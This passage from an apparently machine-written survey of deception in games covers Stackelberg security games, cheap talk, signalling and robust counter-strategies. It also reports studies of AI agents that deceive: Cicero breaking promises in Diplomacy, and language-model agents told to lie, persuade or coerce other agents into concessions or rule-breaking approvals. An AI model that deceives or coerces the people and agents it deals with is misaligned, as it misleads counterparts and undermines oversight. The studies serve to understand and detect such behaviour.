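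The adjustment has to depend on what she learns. Gan and colleagues introduce the idea with a defender who subtracts 0.01 from B's coverage in every case. This removes the gain from pretending that the targets are equal. But an attacker who really values them at 3 and 1 would then face coverage of 0.75 and 0.24 and slightly prefer B, and she would lose 0.76, more than she lost to the lie. She does better to subtract 0.01 only when the attacker appears to value the targets equally, and to leave the (3/4, 1/4) schedule unchanged. If these are the only two types she might face, both then do best to behave honestly, and the rule reduces her payoff by only 0.01 against an attacker who really values the targets equally.

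To compare rules, Gan and colleagues shift the defender's payoffs so that none is negative. They divide what she gets when the attacker lies optimally by what she would get if he were truthful, and take the lowest ratio over all types. Her lowest payoff would be a poor measure, because no rule can beat maximin against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to hers. In the guard example with these two types, after adding 1 to her payoffs, the ratio is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, if she ignores the possibility of lying, and 0.49/0.5, or 0.98, if she uses the adjusted rule.

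If the list of types is finite, a fast algorithm finds the best rule. It sets a target ratio and works through the types, starting with those best for the defender. For each type, it looks for the lightest coverage that achieves the ratio without giving earlier types a reason to imitate this one. If it succeeds for every type, it tries a higher ratio. Under the resulting rule, every type does best by being honest.

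For infinite or unknown sets of types, Gan and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The defender keeps the schedule she has learned, but when the apparent type is indifferent between several targets, she picks one at random, favouring those that are better for her, and steers him towards it. This makes lying riskier, but it can still be profitable. In the guard example, an impostor who pretends that the targets are equal would have to attack each half the time, so his expected payoff would fall from 3/2 to 1, which is still more than 3/4.

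They tested these rules on random games, including games with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types, and averaged the results over at least 50 runs. When they drew all the types at random, a defender who ignored manipulation did almost as well as one who used the best rule. When they added a single zero-sum type, other types could gain by imitating it, and the defender who ignored manipulation did far worse. A defender therefore has most to lose from lies if she would find a zero-sum attacker believable. The best rule sometimes came close to a ratio of 1, and the simpler rule usually did worse than the best rule but better than ignoring manipulation. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, computing the best rule took 481 seconds and the simpler one 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to find the ordinary schedules.

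### Lies in other Stackelberg games

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who knows how likely each type of follower is. In its example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices. Half the time the poacher values area 1 more, and half the time he values both areas equally. When he values area 1 more, he can hide this by acting as if he valued both equally. The ranger then patrols both areas equally, which raises the poacher's expected payoff from 0 to 1, and the ranger's payoff averages 0.

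She can stop this by choosing a schedule that makes area 2 the better target for any poacher who seems to value the areas equally. An imitator would then have to attack area 2 as well, and would expect a loss. She gains slightly less from catching a poacher in area 2, so she averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers never lied. If she used one schedule for both types, her average would be 0 at best.

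Finding the best policy is much harder in general Stackelberg games. With $n$ types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/n$ of the best possible payoff unless P = NP. Considering the types one at a time already guarantees $1/n$. Linear programming can solve the problem efficiently if the policy may choose among outcomes at random and must make honesty optimal for every type.

The follower's lie can even help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation, where each loses 1, to mutual defection, where each loses 2. If the follower behaves as though he likes mutual cooperation best, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and each loses only 1. The follower has to cooperate too to keep up the lie, so it has the same effect as a binding promise.

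In the same paper's simulations, a leader who trusted every follower usually earned nearly as much as she would have if they had been honest. Gan and colleagues suggest that in random games, some lies happen to help the leader, and these offset the lies that hurt her. Her losses were greatest when payoffs were about halfway between unrelated and fully opposed, and they grew with the number of follower types. When payoffs are fully opposed and the leader knows it, the follower has nothing to lie about. But a real attacker's payoffs are not drawn at random, so these averages are weak grounds for trusting what an attacker reports.

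Both of these papers by Gan and colleagues restrict the games or the lies they consider. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any payoffs in any finite game. In one of its examples, the leader chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right. The leader gets 1 from top-left and 0 from everything else. The follower gets 0 from top-left, 1 from bottom-left, and $\alpha$ from right whatever the leader does. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the leader plays top 90% of the time, which makes left worth exactly 0.1 to the follower, so he plays left and she gets 0.9. If he behaves as though right were worth 0.99, she can play top only 1% of the time, so he gets 0.99 and she gets 0.01.

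The follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. He behaves as though he would answer any other commitment in the way that hurts her most, so she settles for the commitment he wants. Birmpas and colleagues show that he can always compute an optimal table of fake payoffs in polynomial time. He can also make the outcome he wants the only equilibrium of the fake game, with an arbitrarily small loss to himself. In the example, if he pretended that right was worth exactly 1, the leader would get 0 whatever she did and might choose anything, so he can claim 0.99 instead to give her a reason to choose what he wants.

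### Disguised routes

In deceptive path planning, an agent disguises its goal while travelling to it. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) mentions this among the applications that have drawn interest to deceptive AI, along with military drones and defence against cyber attacks.

A small example shows the trade-offs. A van starts 10 km from each of two depots, A and B, which are 12 km apart. A watcher thinks the two are equally likely destinations and that drivers tend to prefer short routes, as in the noisy version of inverse reinforcement learning. When the van has reached point $n$, she judges the depots by the distance $d$ that remains to each:

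$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta\,[\,d(n, \text{B}) - d(n, \text{A})\,]$$

She therefore favours whichever depot is nearer. Suppose the van is going to A. Driving straight there reveals the goal at once. If it first drives 8 km to the point midway between the depots, both remain equally near, and she learns nothing until it turns towards A for the last 6 km. This route is 14 km long, so hiding the goal adds 4 km to the trip.

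To fake, the van could drive all the way to B and then across to A, a total of 22 km. With $\beta = 0.5$, this longer detour would make her more confident of B, 99.8% sure by the time the van got there. But she would still begin to favour A when the van was 6 km from it, as before, because no route can get closer to A while B is still the nearer depot.

If the watcher simply sends a guard to the more likely depot, the van can deceive her with a shorter route. It can aim 1 km to B's side of the midway point and then turn towards A, driving about 15 km in total. B is the nearer depot until shortly after the turn. But if she knew that vans always did this, she could infer from a slight lean towards B that the van was going to A.

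Alon and colleagues describe work by Strouse and others that rewards competing agents for hiding their goals by reducing the mutual information between those goals and their actions. Mutual information measures how much the actions reveal about the goal, on average, to an observer who knows the agent's strategy. In the two-state game, truthful play reveals one bit, as does always playing the wrong action, while a coin toss reveals none. The reward therefore encourages hiding but not that kind of faking. To measure how badly an observer is mistaken, Alon and colleagues compare the strategy it assumes with the one the agent uses.

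### Observers who expect deception

In their own study, Alon and colleagues simulate a buyer and a seller who care only about their own gains, with no reward for concealment. They vary how deeply each reasons about the other. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value to her minus the distance walked. The seller, who knows the distances but not the values, sees her choice and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

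Each player assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply:

| Player | Sees the other as | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | (no model) | Takes the fruit that is better value for the walk |
| Trusting seller | Naive buyer | Infers her tastes and charges more for the fruit she likes |
| Bluffing buyer | Trusting seller | Takes a nearby fruit even if she dislikes it |
| Sceptical seller | Bluffing buyer | Ignores cheap choices but believes costly ones |
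| Second-guessing buyer | Sceptical seller | Bluffs slightly more when the distances are similar |

The simulated players sometimes make mistakes, but this example assumes they don't, to make the incentives easier to see. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If she is naive, she walks to the orange, gaining 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges 9, so she gains another 0.5 when she buys it. If she bluffs, she takes the apple and loses 0.5. The trusting seller now thinks she values the apple at anything from 1 to 10, and maximises his expected income by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. She buys the orange and gains 4.75, which brings her total to 4.25, compared with 1 if she is naive.

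At this distance every bluffing buyer takes the apple, so the seller can't learn anything about a buyer's taste from the choice. A sceptical seller recognises this and charges 5 for each fruit. He avoids a false belief, but still lacks the information he would get from naive buyers. Averaged over all possible tastes, he earns 5.41 from naive buyers in this example, compared with 4.99 from bluffing buyers if he trusts them and 5.00 if he doesn't.

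Scepticism is more useful to the seller when the buyer's choice takes effort. If a buyer walks to the farther fruit even though bluffers favour the nearer one, the sceptical seller takes this as strong evidence that she likes it very much. This leaves the buyer little room for further tricks. In the simulations, the second-guessing buyer behaved much like the bluffing buyer, because the seller would otherwise have overcharged her for the fruit she preferred. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of reasoning more deeply level off, at least in settings like this one.

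Studies of other games found similar results. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, cites tests with repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which reasoning beyond two levels brought no significant benefit. It also cites an analysis of human play which found that people reason about 1.5 levels deep on average, although some researchers number the levels differently. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to two levels for this reason. Two levels are enough for an agent to consider what others believe about it. For example, a move that helps the red side may give a red player away only if the blue player knows what the red player can see.

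### The cost of too much suspicion

A player can benefit from reasoning more deeply than an opponent, but can lose out by overestimating that opponent. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows this with simulations of a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

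The simplest senders either make random offers or follow a mechanical rule, starting at zero and then offering more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A receiver who knows about both kinds can usually tell them apart from the first offer. She refuses low offers from a mechanical sender until they improve, but accepts any offer from a random sender that meets her minimum, because refusing would not affect later offers.

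A more sophisticated sender exploits this by imitating the random kind. He opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a mechanical sender would never do, and then offers as little as possible. The receiver concludes that he is random and accepts. A receiver who reasons one level deeper recognizes the imitation and refuses low offers, pretending that her minimum is higher than it is. Some senders then offer her more.

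The same receiver does badly against simple senders. Because she suspects that random offers might be a trick, she needs five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, whereas the less suspicious receiver needs two. She loses more to mechanical senders. She expects a deceiver to start higher than they do, so she concludes that they are random and accepts most of their offers. A mechanical sender raises his offer only after a refusal, so his offers stay low and she never sees evidence that she is wrong.

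Her mistake comes partly from assuming that a sender who isn't random must reason exactly one level less deeply than she does. The analysis of human play in the survey used a more flexible model, in which a player assigns probabilities to all the levels below her own. A receiver using this model could also consider that the sender is mechanical, and test this by refusing an offer. Players who reason less deeply than their opponents need different protection, because they have no accurate model of whoever is deceiving them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that doesn't fit what the player expects.

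## What an opponent's statements reveal

A player who can't work out another's objective from its behaviour could ask. The answer is usually cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody to anything. How much the listener can learn from it depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

### Talk in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, exchanging messages before play cannot change what either player earns at equilibrium. Let $v$ be the value of the game to the row player. Row can send the same message whatever it knows, ignore column's messages and play its maximin strategy, which earns it at least $v$ on average. Column can do the same, which holds row to at most $v$. Either player would switch to this strategy if it were doing worse than the strategy guarantees, so row earns exactly $v$ in every equilibrium, with or without messages.

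The proof also covers games with private information, where $v$ is an average over what the informed player might know. In a single round of the two-state game with opposed payoffs, where only row knows the state, row averages 1/2. Suppose row announces the state before play. If column believed the announcement, row would say "state 2" in state 1, column would play left to be safe, and row would play top and win 1. Column can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement and row still averages 1/2.

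Row may tell the truth if column can't profit from it. In the negated version of the game, row can announce the state honestly without hurting its own payoff, but column gains nothing from hearing it.

Talk is just as useless for finding out whether the other player is an opponent at all. In the earlier example where column might be a friend or an enemy, both types want row to trust them and play top, so both will claim to be friends.

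At equilibrium each player knows how the other chooses its messages, but real listeners may be more trusting. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and allows for players who are not fully rational. In some of its leading cases, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves. The same can happen in the two-state game. Suppose 70% of column players believe any announcement and the rest know how row behaves. Row does best to announce the wrong state every time. The believers lose 1, while the others infer the true state and lose nothing, so row averages 0.7. If fewer than half were believers, always announcing the wrong state would earn row less than 1/2, and row would do better to pick its announcement at random.

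### When interests partly agree

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much talk can convey when interests are only partly aligned. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. They show that at equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth is in.

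The standard example has a uniform distribution and quadratic losses. Suppose a department needs a budget $t$, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 million, and only the head of the department knows it. The director wants to grant exactly $t$, but the head wants $t + b$, and both know the bias $b$. Each loses the square of the distance between the grant and the amount they wanted.

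The head can't credibly report an exact figure. If the director believed it, the head would ask for $t + b$, and if the director subtracted $b$, the head would ask for still more. But a vague report can be honest. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the head says "low" when $t$ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The director grants the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A head who needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to the low grant than the high one, so exaggerating would leave the head worse off. A head who needs 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so either report is equally good for the head.

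This indifference fixes the position of every cut. If the cuts are $t_1, t_2, \dots$, a head who needs exactly $t_i$ must want an amount midway between the grants on either side:

$$t_i + b = \frac12\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives $t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$, so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before it. For $N$ intervals to fit between 0 and 1, the first must have positive length, which requires $2bN(N-1) < 1$.

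| Bias $b$ | Most messages possible | Cuts | Director's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |

With a single message, as happens at a bias of 0.25, the director learns nothing and always grants 0.5. If the head could be bound to tell the truth, the director's average loss would fall from 0.083 to zero and the head's from 0.146 to 0.0625. Talk can therefore fail even between people whose interests are far from opposed. A smaller bias does not guarantee communication either, because there is always an equilibrium in which the head picks messages at random and the director ignores them. This is known as babbling, and theory cannot rule it out without further assumptions, according to lecture slides from Columbia University.

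### Signals that are too expensive to fake

If an employer asks applicants how good they are, they will all say they are good, according to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. To tell them apart, the employer needs them to do something that takes more effort for less able applicants. Suppose being hired as a good worker is worth 4 to every applicant, and a difficult qualification takes effort worth 2 from an able applicant and 5 from a less able one. Only the able applicants will take it. If it took effort worth 2 from everyone, they would all take it and the employer would learn nothing.

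A signal is credible when an honest sender loses less by sending it than it would gain from being believed, and an impostor would lose more than it would gain. Both can lose the same amount if their gains differ. In the friend-or-enemy game, a distrustful row player uses its maximin mixture, which gives the column player 0.2 if it is a friend and −0.2 if it is an enemy. If the row player trusts the column player and plays top, a friend gets 2 and an enemy gets 1. Trust is therefore worth 1.8 to a friend and 1.2 to an enemy. If the column player can publicly throw away 1.5 before the game, only a friend will do so.

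Giving up some payoff to send a signal doesn't help in a game that both players know to be zero-sum. The row player can guarantee the game's value, $v$, without signaling, and the column player can hold row's winnings to $v$ by ignoring the signal. A row player who gives up payoff to signal therefore ends up with less than $v$.

It can also help if lies are impossible or risky. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes most theory as assuming either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the department head can prove what the department needs or say nothing, but can't lie. Any head whose department needs more than the director grants to silent departments will then show the accounts. This lowers the average need of the departments that stay silent, so the director cuts their grant, and more of them show their accounts. This continues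 until the director learns every department's needs, even with a bias of 0.25. But in the two-state game, where row wants column to stay ignorant in both states, row would never show proof, and column could infer nothing from its silence.

### Promises and lies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a popular setting for studying talk between competitors. Seven players each control a country in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and a player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres. Only one player can win outright, but any two can gain at the expense of the others, so each pair has mixed motives. Players know each other's objectives but have to infer from the talk what the others will do next.

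In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plans its moves and writes messages in English to fit them. In an online league it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta had tried hard to train it to be honest, but *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, gives examples of it breaking agreements and making false promises.

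In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The human players knew they faced a program and recorded their planned moves before each round of messages. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. The researchers used a parser to extract proposed moves from the messages so they could compare them with the planned and final moves.

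Cicero won 20 of the games but persuaded people less often than they persuaded each other. People adopted a move they had not planned 21.1% of the time when another person suggested it, and 10.9% of the time when Cicero did. Cicero adopted such suggestions from people 8.6% of the time. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

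People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages and other people in 7.1% of theirs. Yet the parser flagged Cicero for breaking promises to people in 0.76% of its messages, and people for breaking promises to one another in 1.5% of theirs. These rates are rough, since only about half of the flagged cases were real, and they leave out other kinds of deceit, such as false talk of an alliance.

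The players' own labels measure more directly what they learned from talk. They told one another 45 deliberate lies and suspected 162 messages, but only five of the messages they suspected were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three. People also admitted to 273 lies to Cicero, about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

A computer can detect lies better if it works out who would gain from them. In *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a program translates each proposal into moves for both players and uses Cicero's estimates of future reward to calculate three quantities. The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept the promise. The switch is what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it. The edge is what the sender would gain by luring the recipient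 into the proposed move. A neural network uses these numbers and the text of the message to classify the proposal as deceptive or not.

In a test on 1,000 messages from games between people, the senders had marked 80 messages as lies. The program flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, hardly more than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. On a second set of games, which included Cicero, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the program's warnings.

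The researchers wanted to catch as many lies as possible, but the detector missed three-quarters of them. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. The method also depends on knowing what both sides want. It can expose a false promise from a player whose objective is known, but a lie about the objective itself would distort the numbers it relies on.

### Hidden preferences in negotiation

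Negotiators usually know less about each other than Diplomacy players do. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six agents based on GPT-4.1 negotiate over a sports facility. Each agent had private scores for the options on five issues. The agents had mixed motives, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six.

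The method starts with a list of hypotheses about what the other party wants and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. An offer supports a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, it would give the other party about the score expected of someone who gradually concedes. A language model also extracts preferences from what the other party says. If a hypothesis gives issue $x$ a weight of $w_x$ and the weights add to 1, the method assumes that the other party will name $x$ as important with probability $w_x$.

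Konishi and colleagues compared the estimates with the true scores over 500 negotiations per method. The average squared error was 159 with offers and statements combined, 189 with offers alone, and 163 when a language model guessed the scores directly. When all six agents used the combined method, they reached a unanimous deal in 62% of negotiations, compared with 56% when they used offers alone and 37% when they made no explicit estimates. Adding statements reduced the error for the environmental group from 324 to 201 but raised it for the mayor from 112 to 159.

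The method treats statements as broadly truthful, a limitation that Konishi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one hypothesis gives an issue a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Each time a party says that the issue matters, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis rise fivefold. A party that falsely says so three times can raise those odds 125-fold without giving anything up.

Even an agent that knows the other side's preferences may not benefit from knowing them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied agents based on Qwen3-235B that haggled over ten terms of a car sale. This was also a mixed-motive game, because buyer and seller always disagreed about the price but had independently drawn preferences over terms such as the model and interior, which left room for trades that helped both. In some conditions, one or both agents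 received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and compared the beliefs in the agents' written reasoning with the true preferences.

Informed agents were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. Because they had been given a list of the answers, their accuracy mostly measures how well they used it. Agents without a list had to rely on the conversation and did better than chance but worse than informed agents. The experiment did not measure how often agents lied.

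Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, although that drop could be due to chance. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted without getting much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. When each side was told the other's priorities, their combined score rose from 1.10 to 1.15, so most of the information's benefit came from finding better trades.

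Players rely more on talk in social-deduction games such as Werewolf, where a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others have to identify them through discussion. The two teams' interests are opposed, but the result about talk in zero-sum games does not apply directly, because the members of the larger team don't know who their partners are and could benefit from sharing information. A player's claim to be innocent is not evidence of innocence, since every player would make it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports that language models mislead one another in these games through omission, distortion, misdirection and fabrication.

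### Persuasion, deception and coercion between agents

Smith and colleagues also ran their own experiments, using realistic settings rather than well-known games. In each run, one language-model agent, A, tried to influence another, B. The researchers told A to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with a baseline in which A had no such instruction. Four of the five settings produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts, with six models as A and three as B (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B).

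In one setting, a mixed-motive negotiation, two assistants had to schedule a meeting for their employers, and each could see only its own employer's calendar. Each employer's favourite hour clashed with something in the other's calendar, and exactly one hour was acceptable to both. Assistant A scored 1 for its employer's favourite hour, 0.5 for an acceptable hour, and 0 for a bad hour or no meeting.

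| A's instructions | A got its favourite hour | No meeting | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Persuasion and coercion often got A the hour it wanted, but they also made many negotiations fail, so they barely raised its average score. The coercion runs ended after eight messages instead of twelve, which may explain some of the failures. Only deception gave A a large advantage. When the researchers checked A's statements against the calendars, they found false assertions in 67% of the deception runs. They did not measure what B believed about A's preferences.

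The results depended heavily on which model played B. Sonnet 4.6 conceded A's favourite hour in only 1% of persuasion runs, usually offering the compromise instead, but conceded it in 53% of deception runs. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini conceded it in more than 80% of deception runs. A listener who understood A's incentives would discount any claim about a calendar it could not see, because A would say whatever secured the best hour. But B had the same instructions in every run, including those where A was honest, and was itself told to represent its employer's preferences accurately. The results therefore show how a trusting negotiator fares, and one that expects lies might do better.

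In three other settings, B checked a request from A against a data protection policy, a code review policy or a research plan. Every request broke the rules, so A and B were opposed over whether B should approve it, although they had no payoffs that would make the game formally zero-sum. Instructing A to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for instructing it to persuade and 6 for instructing it to coerce. Part of each increase comes from letting A keep arguing after a rejection, since baseline runs stopped at B's first decision.

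A's behaviour overlapped across the three instructions. A made false claims in 57% of persuasion runs in these settings, compared with 3.5% at baseline, although the persuasion instructions forbade them. In the data protection setting, B approved 48% of requests in deception runs where A made a false claim and 16% where it did not. In code review, the rates were 48% and 44%. Many of the approvals without a recorded false claim rested partly on statements about how the software would run, which A could not know and B could not check.

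In these experiments, A had tools to carry out its threats. For example, it could file a report against B and then threaten to file another. Dafoe and colleagues warn that such coercive abilities are closely related to some cooperative ones. B still usually resisted A's threats. When it rejected a request after a threat, it mentioned the coercion 80% of the time, and it never gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. The average effect of threats was also small because some models refused to coerce, including Sonnet 4.6, which refused in 95% of its runs.

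In the last setting, two agents worked on the same research problem and shared a forum. B had no reason to think their interests differed, but A had secret instructions to draw B into a different line of research. A could influence B only by posting about its own findings. On average, these posts raised B's rate of changing direction by 21 percentage points, and by more than 62 points when both agents were Sonnet 4.6.

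## What a model of an opponent is good for

An opponent model is an estimate of how another player will act, with or without an estimate of why. The simplest model is a count of the player's past moves. Suppose a newcomer to a gaming table sees that one rock, paper, scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The newcomer can predict how she will play at that table without knowing what she wants, or even whether she is playing well.

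### Behaviour and objectives

A rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, may be playing perfectly. This is the equilibrium mixture if the house pays double when scissors beats paper. If the house then drops this rule, a newcomer who has only counted her moves will still expect rock half the time. But if the player wants to win money and adapts to the new rule, she will move to a third of each. The counts only describe her play under the old rule, so to predict what she will do under other rules, or in a situation she has never faced, the newcomer needs some idea of her objective.

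Offering a bargain also requires a model of the objective. The company with two servers would lose 3 from a breach of records and 1 from a breach of payments. If the intruder would gain 1 from records and 3 from payments, and both sides choose at the same time, the company loses 0.75 on average and he gains 0.75. No payment would make both better off. If his gains were only 0.1 and 0.3, both sides would choose with the same probabilities, but he would gain only 0.075 on average. The company could then pay him 0.5 to stay away and both would be better off, provided it could trust him to keep the deal. His attacks follow the same pattern in both cases, so the company could not decide whether to make an offer from even a perfect model of his behaviour alone.

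In a zero-sum game with known payoffs, the only thing left to learn about the opponent is where it plays badly, because its objective is already known and no bargain could benefit both players.

### When information helps and when it hurts

Suppose row has a model that predicts column's next move exactly. In the zero-sum game where row's payoffs are 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, row can answer left with top and right with bottom. Row averages 1.4 if column doesn't know about the model and keeps to its equilibrium mixture, but gets 1 if column knows, because column will then always play right.

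In Chicken, where two drivers each choose whether to swerve or go straight, the same model can lower row's payoff. If column knows that row will foresee its move, column goes straight, because row's best response is then to swerve. The table compares the two games. Its starting point for Chicken is the equilibrium in which each driver tosses a coin.

| Row's average payoff | No model | Model, column unaware | Model, column aware |
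|---|---|---|---|
| Small zero-sum game | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Extra information can't lower row's guaranteed payoff in either game, because row can always ignore it and play its maximin strategy. But drivers in Chicken can usually expect more than their guarantee of 0.5, and how much more depends on what the other driver believes about them. In a zero-sum game, neither player can expect more than the guarantee at equilibrium, so row has nothing beyond that to lose when column learns about the model.

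This argument assumes that the row player makes the best use of what it knows. A player who acts on a wrong model can do much worse than one with no model.

### Exploiting and being exploited

Suppose the house has dropped its special rule, every win pays 1, and the player from the opening example still shows rock half the time out of habit. An opponent who always plays paper beats her rock half the time and loses to her scissors a quarter of the time, gaining 0.25 a round on average. But if she notices and switches to scissors, the opponent loses 1 a round.

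A strategy's exploitability is the most it can lose relative to the value of the game. Playing each sign a third of the time has an exploitability of 0 but wins nothing from her habit. A compromise is to play paper with probability $w$ and choose uniformly otherwise. This risks $w$ to gain $0.25w$, a ratio of four to one for any $w$.

Playing rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds is a better compromise than the mixture above with $w = 1/3$. Both strategies risk 1/3, but this one gains 1/6 and the mixture gains only 1/12. The mixture gains less because it plays scissors 2/9 of the time, and scissors is the worst sign against someone who favours rock. Dropping scissors doesn't raise the risk, since an opponent who plays scissors or paper still wins at most 1/3 on average.

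### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found a general way to compute such compromises in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They imagine facing a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of hands exactly as the old version did and the rest in an unknown way.

The method has three steps. The player first builds a model $\hat y$ of the opponent's behaviour from past play. Then it sets up a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise do anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a chance event that leads to one of two copies of the game, where only the opponent learns which copy they are in. Finally, the player solves the modified game for an equilibrium and uses its own half. In a zero-sum game with payoff $u$, this strategy maximises

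$$p\, u(x, \hat y) + (1-p) \min_y u(x, y)$$

The first term rewards exploiting the model, and the second penalises being exploitable. Against the opponent who favours rock, the result depends on $p$ as follows.

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | A third of each sign | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
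| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

At 75% trust, the player should use the mixture of rock and paper. Always playing paper would average $0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 1 = -0.0625$ a round in the modified game, so even a model that is right three-quarters of the time does not justify always playing the best response to it.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response unless it is also more exploitable. A strategy that earned more without being more exploitable would score higher on the first term and at least as high on the second, so the restricted Nash response would not have maximised their sum.

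They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{18}$ game states. To make the game manageable, they grouped similar hands, reducing it to about 6 billion states. They usually built each model by counting a program's choices over 5 million hands. One target was A60, a program left over from a failed attempt at exploitative play. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

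| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the A60 model | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to it | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The best response lost heavily to every other program. The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as near-equilibrium play did, with only small losses against the other programs. Aiming at one opponent is still of little use against a different one. Against the whole field, the seven restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78, while the near-equilibrium program averaged 56.

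Johanson and colleagues dealt with unknown opponents by giving a program four restricted responses and letting it choose among them based on how well each was doing in a 1,000-hand match. The program won more than near-equilibrium play did against two competition programs it had no model of. It did poorly against them when it was given four best responses instead.

A single value of $p$ treats the model as equally reliable in every situation, although some situations come up in thousands of recorded hands and others in none. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling) addresses incomplete and inaccurate data with a follow-up method that sets the weight separately for each situation.

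Outside zero-sum games, the safeguard also requires a model of the opponent's objective. The free copy of the opponent does whatever is best for itself, which is the worst thing for the player only if their interests are opposed. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a version for these games in which each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays its best response, so the player has to know the opponent's payoffs. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* instead uses one setting for confidence in the prediction and another for how much the player is willing to risk.

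### Risking only what the opponent has given away

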